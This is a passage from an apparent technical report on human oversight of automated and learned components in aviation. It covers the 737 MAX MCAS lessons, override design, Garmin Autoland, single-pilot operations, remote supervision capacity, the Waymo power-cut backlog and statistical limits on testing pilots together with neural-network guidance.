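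In *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that Boeing had evidence against this assumption. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. On the Ethiopian flight, the crew cut off the motor about 35 seconds after the first activation. That activation alone had moved the stabiliser 2.5° in nine seconds.

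The NTSB explained part of this gap in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor fault that caused it. In the accidents, that fault also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off warnings of unreliable speed and altitude. The crews had to identify the stabiliser problem among these other warnings, which the test pilots did not face.

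The pilots lacked information that would have helped them. Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. A message warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed was meant to be standard, but it did not work on most aircraft because Boeing had tied it to an optional display. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault and dealt with it by switching off the stabilizer motor. They left this out of their written report, so the next crew did not learn of it.

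The cut-off switches also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, leaving them only a hand-turned wheel. The wheel is very hard to move at high speed if the stabiliser is badly out of position, and the Ethiopian crew could not move it enough. Flight data suggest that they switched the power back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers account for all the alerts a fault can trigger when making assumptions about how pilots will respond. It asked the FAA to work with human factors experts on better methods for checking those assumptions. It also asked the FAA to set standards for diagnostic tools that show crews which failure matters most. An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, said that the FAA had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function.

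Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and to stay off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5°. MCAS now activates only once for each high-angle event, and pilots can always counter it by pulling on the column. The FAA also required the disagreement message, new procedures and simulator training. In 2022, the US Congress exempted two later versions of the MAX from a deadline for modern crew alerting. In return, it required another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings across the MAX fleet.

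The lesson about assumed pilot responses applies fully to learned components. "The pilot will go around" is the same kind of claim as "the pilot will cut off the trim", and it needs evidence from pilots who do not expect the failure and who face every alert that would accompany it. The lessons about relying on a single data source and about repeated activation also apply. Better assurance of the MCAS code would not have prevented either accident, because the code met its requirements. Learning assurance would not help either if the runway system's specification assumed unrealistic pilot responses.

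One limit of the comparison is that a runway network can go wrong even when every sensor works, whereas investigators could work out exactly what MCAS would do once they knew of the sensor fault. The network's designers therefore have more possible failures to consider and are less likely to list them all.

### Designing an override

An override is an operator action that cancels or replaces what the automation is doing. It should take one obvious action, the operator should get confirmation that it worked, and the automation should not restart without alerting the operator. MCAS met none of these criteria. Pulling back on the column stops unwanted nose-down trim on earlier 737s, but it did not stop MCAS. The trim switches stopped it for only five seconds.

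An override must also respond to the action people naturally take. In 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines A300 accidentally selected go-around mode while landing at Nagoya. The pilots pushed the control column forward to continue the descent. In that mode, pushing did not disconnect the autopilot, which moved the stabiliser to raise the nose. The aircraft eventually stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

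Making the override more sensitive creates the opposite risk, that someone will trigger it by accident. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines TriStar were busy with a faulty landing-gear light when somebody probably bumped the control column, switching off the function that held the altitude. Nobody noticed the slow descent, and the aircraft flew into the Florida Everglades, killing about 100 people. A designer has to set a threshold between an accidental touch and a deliberate push, and make the system clearly announce when the override has been triggered, in case the threshold is wrong.

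For cars, the United Nations regulation requires steering input to exceed a threshold of both force and duration before it overrides the system. The off switch also needs protection against accidental use, such as a double press, and the car must ensure that the driver has control of the steering when the system is switched off. A visual signal then shows that the system is off, along with a sound unless one has already accompanied a takeover request. The car may not automatically switch to a lesser form of continuous steering or speed control, which could leave the driver believing that the car was still driving itself. After a minimum risk manoeuvre, the system stays unavailable until the driver restarts the vehicle.

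Confirmation has to show the action's effect, not only that the pilot pressed a button. In 2016, the crew of an Emirates Boeing 777 tried to go around at Dubai just after the wheels had touched the runway. They pressed the go-around switch, but the aircraft disables that switch after touchdown. The engines stayed at idle, the crew noticed too late, and the aircraft sank back onto the runway. Everyone on board survived, but a firefighter died.

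In the runway system, a single press of the go-around button should end camera guidance and start the climb, at any height where the pilot might need it. The display should show that the camera is disconnected and that thrust is rising. Camera guidance should stay off until the pilot selects it for a new approach. The pilot should also be able to disconnect the camera without losing the rest of the autopilot, because people are less likely to use an override that also takes away useful help.

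### Limits a pilot cannot exceed

Some aircraft also limit what the pilot can do. On a modern Airbus in normal operation, the flight-control computers stop the pilot from stalling the aircraft, banking beyond 67° or pulling more than 2.5 times the force of gravity, however far the pilot moves the sidestick. Boeing's 777 and 787 warn the pilot and increase the control forces as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go past it.

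The main argument for hard limits is that they save time in an emergency. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and get close to the best climb the wing can produce, without having to judge how near the aircraft is to a stall. Hard limits also protect against the crude control movements that people make when startled.

Supporters of the Boeing approach reply that designers cannot foresee every emergency, and that the pilot may need to use all of the aircraft's structural strength. They often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell out of control over the Pacific in 1985. The crew recovered with a pull of about five times the force of gravity, which damaged the aircraft but saved everyone on board. However, limits on bank and angle of attack might have prevented the fall, which weakens the example.

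A more serious objection is that a hard limit is only as reliable as the data behind it. In 2008, false angle-of-attack data on a Qantas A330 led the flight-control computers to pitch the nose down twice in level flight. The captain pulled back, but at first the aircraft did not respond. More than 100 people were injured. In 2014, frozen sensors had a similar effect on a Lufthansa A321, and its crew regained full control only by switching off some of the air data units, which was a kind of override but hardly an obvious one.

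The two manufacturers' safety records cannot settle the argument, since their aircraft differ in many other ways. But the accidents suggest a rule for learned components. A hard limit is defensible if it protects against a physical danger such as a stall, and if conventional software calculates it from several independent sensors. A limit based on a neural network's interpretation of an image meets neither condition, so the runway network should never be able to stop a pilot from leaving the path it has calculated.

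Cars raise the same issue. The United Nations regulation guarantees that the driver can override the system, but it also allows the car to weaken or suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision. If the car has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, this exception lets it block the driver's correct input.

### When the system questions or replaces the pilot

Where procedures require somebody to validate a decision, EASA expects the system to ask the operator for a cross-check (objective HF-04). Crews already follow a two-person rule for important actions, which catches errors and keeps the second person informed. EASA wants the request to arrive early enough for the operator to intervene. It should also come in a suitable form, for example on a screen when the pilot is listening to the radio.

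Like a takeover, a cross-check is useful only if the pilot has enough time for it. Ten kilometres from the runway, the system can ask the pilot to confirm runway 27 left. In the last 60 metres, asking for confirmation would take time needed for a go-around, and a hurried "yes" would be poor evidence that the pilot had checked anything.

Under Objective HF-07, the system should detect poor decisions by the operator in a time-critical situation, then alert and assist the operator. EASA suggests that the system could recognise such a situation from the phase of flight, how fast the operator uses the controls, or stress in the operator's voice. The system would predict the outcome of the decision, look for a better option and present it in time for the operator to carry it out.

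EASA accepts that a decision can be judged only against the information the person had, which makes HF-07 hard to meet. If a pilot continues an approach when the camera and satellite positions disagree, the decision may be reckless, or the pilot may be able to see the runway clearly. A stressed voice shows that the pilot is under pressure, but a pilot making the right decision would sound stressed too. The alert should therefore depend on something measurable, such as the height below which the crew agreed not to continue if the positions disagreed. Under HF-07, the system should alert and assist, but it does not have to take control.

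Garmin's emergency Autoland is designed to take over a light aircraft when the pilot is incapacitated. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself when the pilot stops responding. It then chooses an airport, flies there, radios air traffic control and lands, using satellite navigation rather than a camera to find the runway. A pilot who recovers can cancel it by pressing the autopilot disconnect button.

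Garmin Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure on a flight from Aspen, Colorado. According to FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*, this happened at 23,000 feet and Autoland activated automatically. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Garmin confirmed the activation and landing in a statement reproduced in Thurber (2025), *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*.

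The pilots were conscious and had put on oxygen masks. FLYING reports that they chose to monitor the system instead of disengaging it because the flying conditions were complex. The aircraft's owner said the pilots were ready to resume manual control if the system malfunctioned, according to SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*. People on the ground could not easily tell that the pilots were conscious. Autoland automatically broadcast a radio message that the pilot was incapacitated. The FAA said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025).

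The pilots' choice was reasonable, since lack of oxygen can impair judgement before a person notices it. However, Autoland was not built for quite this situation. It could announce that no pilot was available, but its message did not cover a crew who were awake and supervising. This gap in the handover design matters because controllers would treat the two situations differently, for example when deciding whether to ask the aircraft to change course.

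One successful landing is also weak evidence of reliability, since it rules out only success rates below 5% at 95% confidence. The case for Autoland rests on its certification tests and on the fact that a passenger alone with an unconscious pilot would otherwise usually crash. Its use is spreading on that basis. *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026) reported FAA and EASA approval for a single-engine Pilatus in September 2026. The FAA certified a version for the Epic E1000 AX soon afterwards, with several activation buttons around the cabin (Ryan, 2026, *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*).

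An automatic go-around in the runway system would be harder to justify, because the pilot is normally awake and may be right. The system should therefore start one without the pilot's approval only when there is too little time for the pilot to respond, and the pilot should be able to cancel it with one press.

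## Supervising with fewer or remote operators

Letting a pilot cancel a go-around with one press is useful only if a pilot is in the seat, awake and watching that aircraft. Manufacturers and regulators are considering operations that don't meet these conditions. A pilot who flies alone while a colleague sleeps has nobody to check their decisions. A supervisor on the ground has only the information the aircraft's sensors transmit, and may be busy with one vehicle when another needs help.

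### One pilot during cruise

European rules require two pilots on every jet airliner. Under extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would fly alone for parts of the cruise while the other slept, and both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. EASA commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots on duty throughout. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combined reviews of earlier research with industry interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

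The researchers divided the crew's work into coordinating the flight, controlling the aircraft's movement, managing its path and dealing with emergencies. They then took about 25 scenarios, from a routine radio call to a fire, and asked what would change if each one arose while a pilot was working alone for up to 150 minutes. The autopilot would stay on, and the pilot would wake the other pilot if the work became too much.

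Handing control to a resting pilot takes time because people think less clearly after waking. Earlier research suggests this effect, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. EASA's guidance on short naps in the cockpit recommends a 20-minute recovery before the pilot takes control. Most pilots in one simulator experiment found it hard to keep to a fixed recovery period, and several thought it unrealistic, especially for a captain woken by an emergency. People also judge their own recovery poorly, so a captain may feel ready before being fully alert.

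In the other experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just broken off a period of solo flying. This is weak evidence that sleep inertia is harmless, because few pilots took part and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The crews also said it was difficult to work together again afterwards.

After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds to act effectively. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time. Rutten and colleagues could not establish that this was feasible.

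A second pilot also notices when the first falls ill. In an older study of simulated subtle incapacitation, fellow crew members took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, or 90 seconds on average. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that detects every kind of incapacitation, and they expected pilots to reject intrusive sensors. Software could look for strange control inputs, but a healthy pilot may make no inputs for long periods during cruise. A cabin attendant could check every 15 minutes, but a sudden illness would then go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

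The report estimates the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation among airline pilots aged 55 to 65 at about one in a million. If that figure is per flight hour, whatever replaces the pilot would have to fail less than once in 1,000 uses to keep the combined rate below one in a billion, the limit for catastrophic system failures. Drowsiness is a more common danger. In the simulator, 80% of crews reported high levels of fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

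The lone pilot also loses the second pilot's cross-check. One participant dealing with a medical emergency chose an unsuitable diversion airport, and the crew corrected this only when the resting pilot returned. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, and earlier research on automation bias found that two pilots sharing a display missed automation failures about as often as one pilot alone. The second pilot probably helps most with decisions that need discussion, such as where to divert. Rutten and colleagues concluded that current software could check only some of these decisions.

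Toilet breaks are a more basic obstacle. The lone pilot has to stay strapped in, but healthy pilots need the toilet every two hours or slightly longer on average, which is less than the 150-minute period in the experiments.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that "an equivalent level of safety" could not currently be demonstrated. Manufacturers had not given them details of the systems that would monitor the pilot or support the handover, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work. This lack of evidence is enough to withhold approval, but it does not prove that every possible design would be less safe.

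### The dispute over reduced crews

Manufacturers argue that cockpits are automated enough for one pilot to manage long parts of the cruise, given new procedures and training. They can point out that pilots already fly alone when a colleague naps or goes to the toilet. Longer rest periods might also leave the crew fresher for the landing, although one study could not determine whether they would.

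Long-haul flights often carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns to rest, and eMCO aims to reduce the number needed. Assuming that the legal limits on pilots' duty time stayed the same, Rutten and colleagues found new costs for equipment and training but no clear savings. Savings depend on letting two pilots work longer flights, which would make fatigue a greater concern.

Pilot associations reject the idea more broadly. In a paper for the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the international pilots' federation IFALPA argued that automation cannot compensate for a missing pilot without compromising safety, and doubted that the risks would ever be tolerable. *Aeromedical concerns with extended minimum crew operations*, by four aerospace medicine specialists (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025), likewise describes the two-pilot flight deck as a main safeguard.

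The study supports what the associations say about present technology, but not a claim about what will never be possible. In a statement carried by Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, pilots said the result validated their concerns but was "not a final verdict". Both sides have an interest in the outcome, because pilots could lose jobs and manufacturers could gain sales. A trial of a complete system with sleeping pilots and unexpected failures would be more informative than either side's judgement.

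EASA has become more cautious about reducing flight crews. In an early version of its AI roadmap, it foresaw possible single-pilot airliners by 2030 and fully autonomous ones by 2035, according to Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*. In *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, Goytia (2025) reported in January that the agency had postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030. After the study appeared in June, Dharma (2025) reported in *EASA suspends research on single-pilot operations* that EASA had suspended the research. In *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns*, AFM (2025) described a temporary pause in the move towards approval while exploratory work continued, and expected Airbus to continue its own development.

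### Remote oversight

EASA's plans for learned components extend beyond single-pilot operations. Its announcement of Proposed Issue 03 described Level 3 operations in which the operator may be "remotely present, or not present". The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) summarises two arrangements from the proposal. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" takes over the monitoring.

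In the runway example, if the camera detects an occupied taxiway when the aircraft is 60 metres above the ground, about 13 seconds remain to complete a go-around, and a well-prepared pilot on board needs 9.7 seconds. If the supervisor is on the ground instead, and the data link delays the alert and the supervisor's command by half a second each, the margin is 2.3 seconds. A supervisor who was looking at another aircraft could easily take that long to work out which one the alert concerns. The aircraft therefore has to start the go-around itself, and the supervisor's useful decisions come earlier in the approach or after the climb has begun.

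A remote supervisor also lacks cues that nobody thought to transmit. Rutten and colleagues note that a burning smell may be the only sign of a fire on board. A pilot in the cockpit would notice it, but a remote supervisor would need a smoke detector in the right place or a call from someone in the cabin.

The link between an aircraft and its remote supervisor can fail. The aircraft can then go around or circle, but it eventually has to land, so it must be able to land unsupervised, at least in an emergency. If the camera were its only means of finding the runway, the aircraft would depend entirely on the neural network when nobody could correct the network's errors. The designer should give the aircraft another way to find the runway, such as the satellite navigation that Garmin's Autoland uses.

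### Whether delegated oversight is human oversight

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA intends both arrangements to satisfy the human oversight requirement in Article 14 of the AI Act. This is hard to defend for delegated oversight, because during the flight nobody can notice an error and correct it in time.

The best argument for the claim is that people still exercise control before and after the flight, by choosing what the oversight system checks, testing it and deciding whether the fleet may keep flying. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, in which people shift from moment-to-moment control to work before and after the automated task as automation increases. It adds that constant monitoring would defeat the purpose of giving a system autonomy.

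*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes what such work could involve in air traffic control. Experienced controllers would keep testing the AI, look for recurring errors across different parts of the airspace and decide when to use it. Engineers would trace the causes of the problems controllers report.

This kind of oversight works only if people learn of a fault and respond quickly enough. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 camera-guided landings a day, and a flaw in the network causes a dangerous error on one landing in 1,000. If engineers review the records once a week, they can expect about seven such errors before they discover the flaw. The oversight system has to catch every one without human help, because grounding the fleet protects only later flights.

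*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) classifies oversight for critical infrastructure in plainer language, listing the human role in fully automated operation as "None". It treats this as acceptable where people are physically too slow, as in balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds, provided the design ensures safety. The last seconds of a landing are a similar case. An independent monitor that compares the position estimated from the camera with a satellite position may protect the aircraft better than a person could, and the case for using it is stronger if it is not presented as human oversight.

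The wording of Article 14 leaves some room for EASA's interpretation. It calls for people to oversee AI systems "during the period in which they are in use". A regulator could take that period to mean the years a fleet spends in service rather than each flight. However, an oversight system can check only what its designers specified, so it can miss unexpected problems that a watching pilot could notice. "Automatic monitoring with human oversight of the fleet" would therefore be a more accurate name than "delegated oversight".

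The label also affects who is accountable. EASA's 2026 conference paper tells aviation authorities to ask who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but does not answer the question. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, which would rule out delegated oversight. There may be time to settle the matter, since Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, said in the same article that EASA expects no approvals at Level 3A before 2035 and the first at Level 3B in 2050.

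### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Remote supervision saves staff only if one person can look after several vehicles. Robotics researchers call the number of vehicles one person can handle the fan-out, and estimate it as

vehicles per supervisor = (time a vehicle runs unattended / time each intervention takes) + 1.

If each vehicle runs for 20 minutes before it needs help, and each intervention takes 2 minutes, the supervisor can help ten other vehicles while the first runs unattended. The fan-out is therefore 20/2 + 1 = 11.

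The formula assumes that vehicles request help one after another, with no overlaps or gaps, so the supervisor is always busy. In practice, requests sometimes overlap and vehicles have to wait. The table shows the average wait if both times vary randomly around the same averages (exponentially distributed), and the longest wait if every vehicle requests help at once and each intervention takes exactly 2 minutes.

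| Vehicles per supervisor | Average wait with random requests | Longest wait if all call at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 56 seconds | 8 minutes |
| 8 | 2.2 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 11 | 4.3 minutes | 20 minutes |

A designer should compare these waits with how long a vehicle can safely go without help. A parked delivery robot might wait 20 minutes, but an aircraft 60 metres above the runway cannot wait even 24 seconds.

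Intervention time must also include the time the supervisor takes to understand a new situation. If that adds a minute to each intervention, the fan-out falls from 11 to 7. A larger team handles requests better when they arrive at random times, because a free supervisor can help a busy one. The larger team has no advantage when all the vehicles need help at once. With ten supervisors and 110 vehicles, the last vehicle still waits 20 minutes.

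### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Robotaxis operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, stopped in the streets and held up traffic. The company suspended its service that evening, as Mission Local (2025) reported, and resumed it the next day.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a power cut. The power cut also caused a spike in these requests, which created a backlog, and some of the delayed responses added to the congestion.

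Waymo's account matches the formula's main weakness, which is that one event can make many vehicles ask for help at once. To take invented figures, suppose one crossing in 20 led to a request, making 350 in all, and each took a minute to answer. If the requests were spread evenly over ten hours, they would arrive about 1.7 minutes apart, and one person could answer them. But if half arrived within 30 minutes, three people would still have 85 waiting at the end of that half hour and would need another 28 minutes to clear them. A company therefore has to staff for the worst half hour as well as the average day.

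A power cut also changes the inputs to the fan-out formula. If a car normally runs for 20 minutes before needing help but meets a difficult junction every 2 minutes during the cut, the fan-out falls from 11 to 2. Congestion may lengthen each intervention as well. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might need to move one car before another could leave. A system that treats every request as a separate problem could send help to the wrong car first.

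Philip Koopman, a self-driving vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". The distinction is useful, but the software's rule for when to ask for help determined how much work the staff received. The car's designers and the control room's managers therefore have to plan for the same emergencies.

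Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. An emergency can increase the need for remote help and also cut the connection it relies on, in which case adding staff would not help.

Waymo immediately told its fleet to pull over and then returned the cars to depots in waves. It later began updating the cars' software to give them more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. If the cars ask for help less often, each operator can supervise more of them, but people then check fewer decisions in unusual conditions. Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), also argued that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. A convincing test would have many cars request help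 at once while part of the network was down.

### Supervisors and safe states in cars, trains and ships

Each form of transport has its own answer to what a vehicle should do while it waits for help.

| Vehicle | Supervisor when nobody on board is driving | Usual safe state | When that state becomes dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Remote staff who answer the car's requests | Stopped, preferably out of traffic | On a railway crossing, or in the path of a fire engine |
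| Driverless train | Control-room staff, sometimes with an attendant on board | Stopped, preferably at a station | In a tunnel during a fire |
| Autonomous ship | A master, who may be ashore | Slowed, anchored or holding position | Near rocks or in a busy channel |
| Aircraft on approach | A pilot, or a remote supervisor at Level 3A | Climbing away, then landing elsewhere or later | When fuel runs low |

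United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, is written for cars with a driver who can take over, so it does not fit a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. The UN's vehicle regulators therefore drafted a broader regulation on automated driving and planned to vote on it in June 2026. It would not by itself govern Waymo's cars in San Francisco, because the United States is not a party to the agreement under which the UN issues such regulations.

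Railways classify automation by what staff still do on the train. At grade of automation 2, the train drives itself between stations while a driver in the cab watches the track and starts each departure. Grade 3 replaces the driver with an attendant, who may be anywhere on the train, and grade 4 needs no staff on board. Several metro lines, including the Copenhagen Metro, run at grade 4. Their tracks are closed to other traffic, so the trains face far fewer unexpected situations than a car does. Most of these lines run without learned components, so their safety record is poor evidence that a neural network would be safe.

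The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has been drafting a code for autonomous ships. Its timetable called for a voluntary version in May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. Negotiators agreed early on that a human master should be responsible for every ship, even if the master is ashore. This assigns responsibility more clearly than EASA has for Level 3, where the question is still open, but it does not ensure that the master can act in time. A ship that loses power 2 kilometres from a rocky coast and drifts towards it at half a metre per second would run aground in about 67 minutes. A remote master might be able to arrange a tug in that time.

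### Why a train can stop and an aircraft cannot

A metro train travelling at 80 kilometres per hour and braking at 1 metre per second squared stops in about 22 seconds and 250 metres. The rails carry its weight whether or not it is moving, and the signalling system keeps other trains out of its section of track. Passengers may be uncomfortable, but the control room can usually take several minutes to work out what went wrong.

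An aeroplane's wings support it only while air flows over them fast enough. At a given angle to the airflow, lift is proportional to the square of the speed, so at half its approach speed an aeroplane would have a quarter of the lift. Raising the nose can make up for some lost speed, but beyond a certain angle the wings stall. The aeroplane therefore has to keep moving until its wheels are on the ground.

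An aircraft can wait by circling, but only while it has fuel. Airlines normally plan for their jets to land with a final reserve of about 30 minutes' flying. If 11 aircraft already down to this reserve called one supervisor at once, the last would use about 20 minutes of it before getting help.

The number of aircraft one remote supervisor can handle therefore depends on the phase of flight. One supervisor might look after several aircraft in cruise, where most problems allow some delay. On final approach, each aircraft would need its own supervisor and, for the last seconds, a fallback that works without the supervisor.

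## Testing people and learned components together

A supervisor, in the cockpit or on the ground, protects an aircraft only from the errors that the supervisor catches. Developers usually test the runway network on images, which measures its error rate but not which errors a pilot would notice. They test the display on pilots, but if the guidance is always correct, the test shows only that pilots can read the display, because they have no errors to catch.

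Suppose a network misplaces the runway on 10 approaches in 1,000, usually by drawing the outline across a field, and pilots catch 95% of these errors. An improved network misplaces it on only 4 approaches in 1,000, but nearly always by choosing a taxiway, and pilots catch only half of those errors. Uncaught errors rise from 0.5 to 2 per 1,000 approaches, even though the improved network makes fewer errors when tested on images alone.

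*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Few of these experiments resembled a cockpit, but they show that a good network and a competent pilot do not necessarily work well together.

### A joint evaluation of the runway system

In a joint evaluation, airline crews fly a full cockpit simulator with the frozen network's outputs, the real display and the real monitors. The pilots should come from several airlines and differ in age, experience and recent hand-flying practice. The manufacturer's test pilots are unsuitable because they know the design too well. Two pilots on one flight deck influence each other, so each crew counts as one trial.

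The wrong outputs should be errors the network has actually made. Invented errors are often too obvious, and simulated scenery may not trigger the mistakes that real camera images cause. Engineers can take errors from flight recordings and reproduce them in the simulator. For example, if the network once outlined a taxiway by mistake, the software can keep the outline on the matching taxiway as the simulated aircraft moves.

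| Scenario | Correct response | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guidance, no alert | Land | Rejection of good guidance; normal workload |
| Correct guidance, false alert close to the ground | Go around | Whether crews follow the agreed procedure |
| Outline jumps to a field, no alert | Go around | Detection of an obvious error |
| Outline on a taxiway, with an alert | Go around | Response time |
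| Outline on a taxiway, no alert | Go around | Whether crews check the guidance unprompted |
| Outline slides slowly off the runway, no alert | Go around | Detection of an error without a sudden change |

Researchers can judge whether a crew noticed the error from what the pilots say, where they look and what they do. A go-around alone is not enough evidence, since the crew may have gone around for an unrelated reason. Response time should run from the start of the error until the aircraft is safe. A wrong acceptance occurs when the crew follows bad guidance past the last height at which a go-around would work. Researchers also have to count wrong rejections of good guidance, because a crew that abandoned every approach would never make a wrong acceptance.

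Pilots can rate their workload on a questionnaire such as NASA's Task Load Index, which has six scales. The researchers should also count missed radio calls, because a crew may report a comfortable workload while neglecting other tasks. A comparison group that flies the same approaches without camera guidance would show whether the guidance makes pilots better or worse at noticing that they are heading for a taxiway.

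### How this fits the existing human-factors rules

AMC 25.1302 is EASA's guidance on how to show that a flight deck meets CS 25.1302. Applicants can show this through similarity to an approved design, a description of the design, analysis, evaluations and tests. Evaluations can take place early, on a mock-up or a simulator that differs from the final product, while tests use equipment that conforms to the design the applicant wants approved. The guidance calls for closer scrutiny of features that are new, complex or highly integrated with other systems, and camera guidance connected to an autopilot has all three characteristics.

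Developers can therefore fit a joint evaluation into the existing process. They could try the two runway outlines on a mock-up, revise them, and run the full set of scenarios once the network and display are final. Similarity to an earlier display would be weak evidence, because a display that works well with radio signals has not been shown to reveal a neural network's mistakes.

AMC 25.1302 sets no minimum number of crews and no maximum rate of missed errors. AMC 25.1309, which covers system safety, treats the probability of crew error as infeasible to calculate. It lets the applicant assume that the crew will respond correctly to a failure if they can recognise it and the response does not overload them. That is reasonable for a familiar failure with a clear warning. But if a taxiway outline is wrong and there is no alert, the applicant would be assuming what the designers need to find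 out, much as Boeing did with pilots' responses to MCAS.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose crews fail to catch an error with probability p. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. For small p, this gives the limit already used for error-free test images:

p = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If 60 crews all take over successfully, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5% (the upper 95% confidence limit). If one of the 60 crews fails, that limit rises to about 7.7%.

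These limits apply only to the situation the crews faced. If researchers divide 60 crews equally among four kinds of error and none fails, the limit for each kind is about 20%. If 15 crews each face all four errors, the 60 results are not independent, because a crew that checks carefully once will probably do so again. The manufacturer therefore has to choose between rough estimates for many kinds of error and a more precise estimate for the most dangerous kind.

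The same mathematics applies to response times. If 60 crews are tested, there is a 95% chance that at least one is among the slowest 5% of all crews. The slowest result is therefore a better guide than the average to how much time the design must allow. In the earlier example, where the error appeared at 60 metres above the ground, about 13 seconds were available for the go-around. If the slowest of the 60 crews needed 15 seconds, the design would fail at that height, even if the average was 8 seconds.

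The safety case combines the crews' miss rate with the failure rates of the network and the monitor. Suppose again that the network produces a dangerous output on 1 approach in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of those. One approach in a million then has a dangerous error and no alert. If crews miss 5% of these errors, one goes undetected in every 20 million approaches, or every 40 million flight hours at one approach every two hours. Leaving aside failures of the fallback, this rate meets the target for hazardous failures but is 25 times too high for catastrophic ones.

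To meet the catastrophic target, crews could miss no more than 1 silent error in 500, and showing that would take tests of about 1,500 crews with no misses. Takeovers that begin with an alert would not count towards the 1,500, because crews have to notice the error themselves, which may be impossible in fog.

### The limits of testing

By the same formula, testing whether the whole system meets the target for catastrophic failures would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years with a thousand simulators running day and night.

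Butler and Finelli (1993) made the general argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and considered whether engineers could avoid the problem by combining several less reliable programs. This works if the programs fail independently, but engineers would have to show that they do, and showing it by testing takes just as long. Knight and Leveson had already found in 1986 that 27 programs written separately to the same specification failed together more often than independence would predict.

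Engineers therefore split the claim into parts that they can support with different evidence. They can use component failure rates for the hardware, conventional review for the monitor, mechanics calculations for the height a go-around needs, and verification software for fully specified functions such as collision avoidance. The joint evaluation has to support only the part about people, and a limit of 5% may be enough if the architecture rarely depends on them.

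The network, its monitor and the pilot can still fail for the same reason. Low sun that causes errors in the network can also dazzle the pilot who is supposed to notice them. The evaluation should therefore include approaches into glare, and if the system is allowed to operate in such light, the designers should use the higher failure rate from those approaches.

### Pilots who expect a failure

Pilots in a simulator usually know that something will go wrong, and experiments have found that they respond faster and more consistently to emergencies they expect. Expectation also affects whether people notice a problem. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task like screening baggage. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1 in 100 did.

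If a pilot meets an error on every third simulated approach, the 3/n limit applies to pilots who are watching for errors. Wrong guidance should be much rarer in service, and pilots on their thousandth uneventful approach may do much worse.

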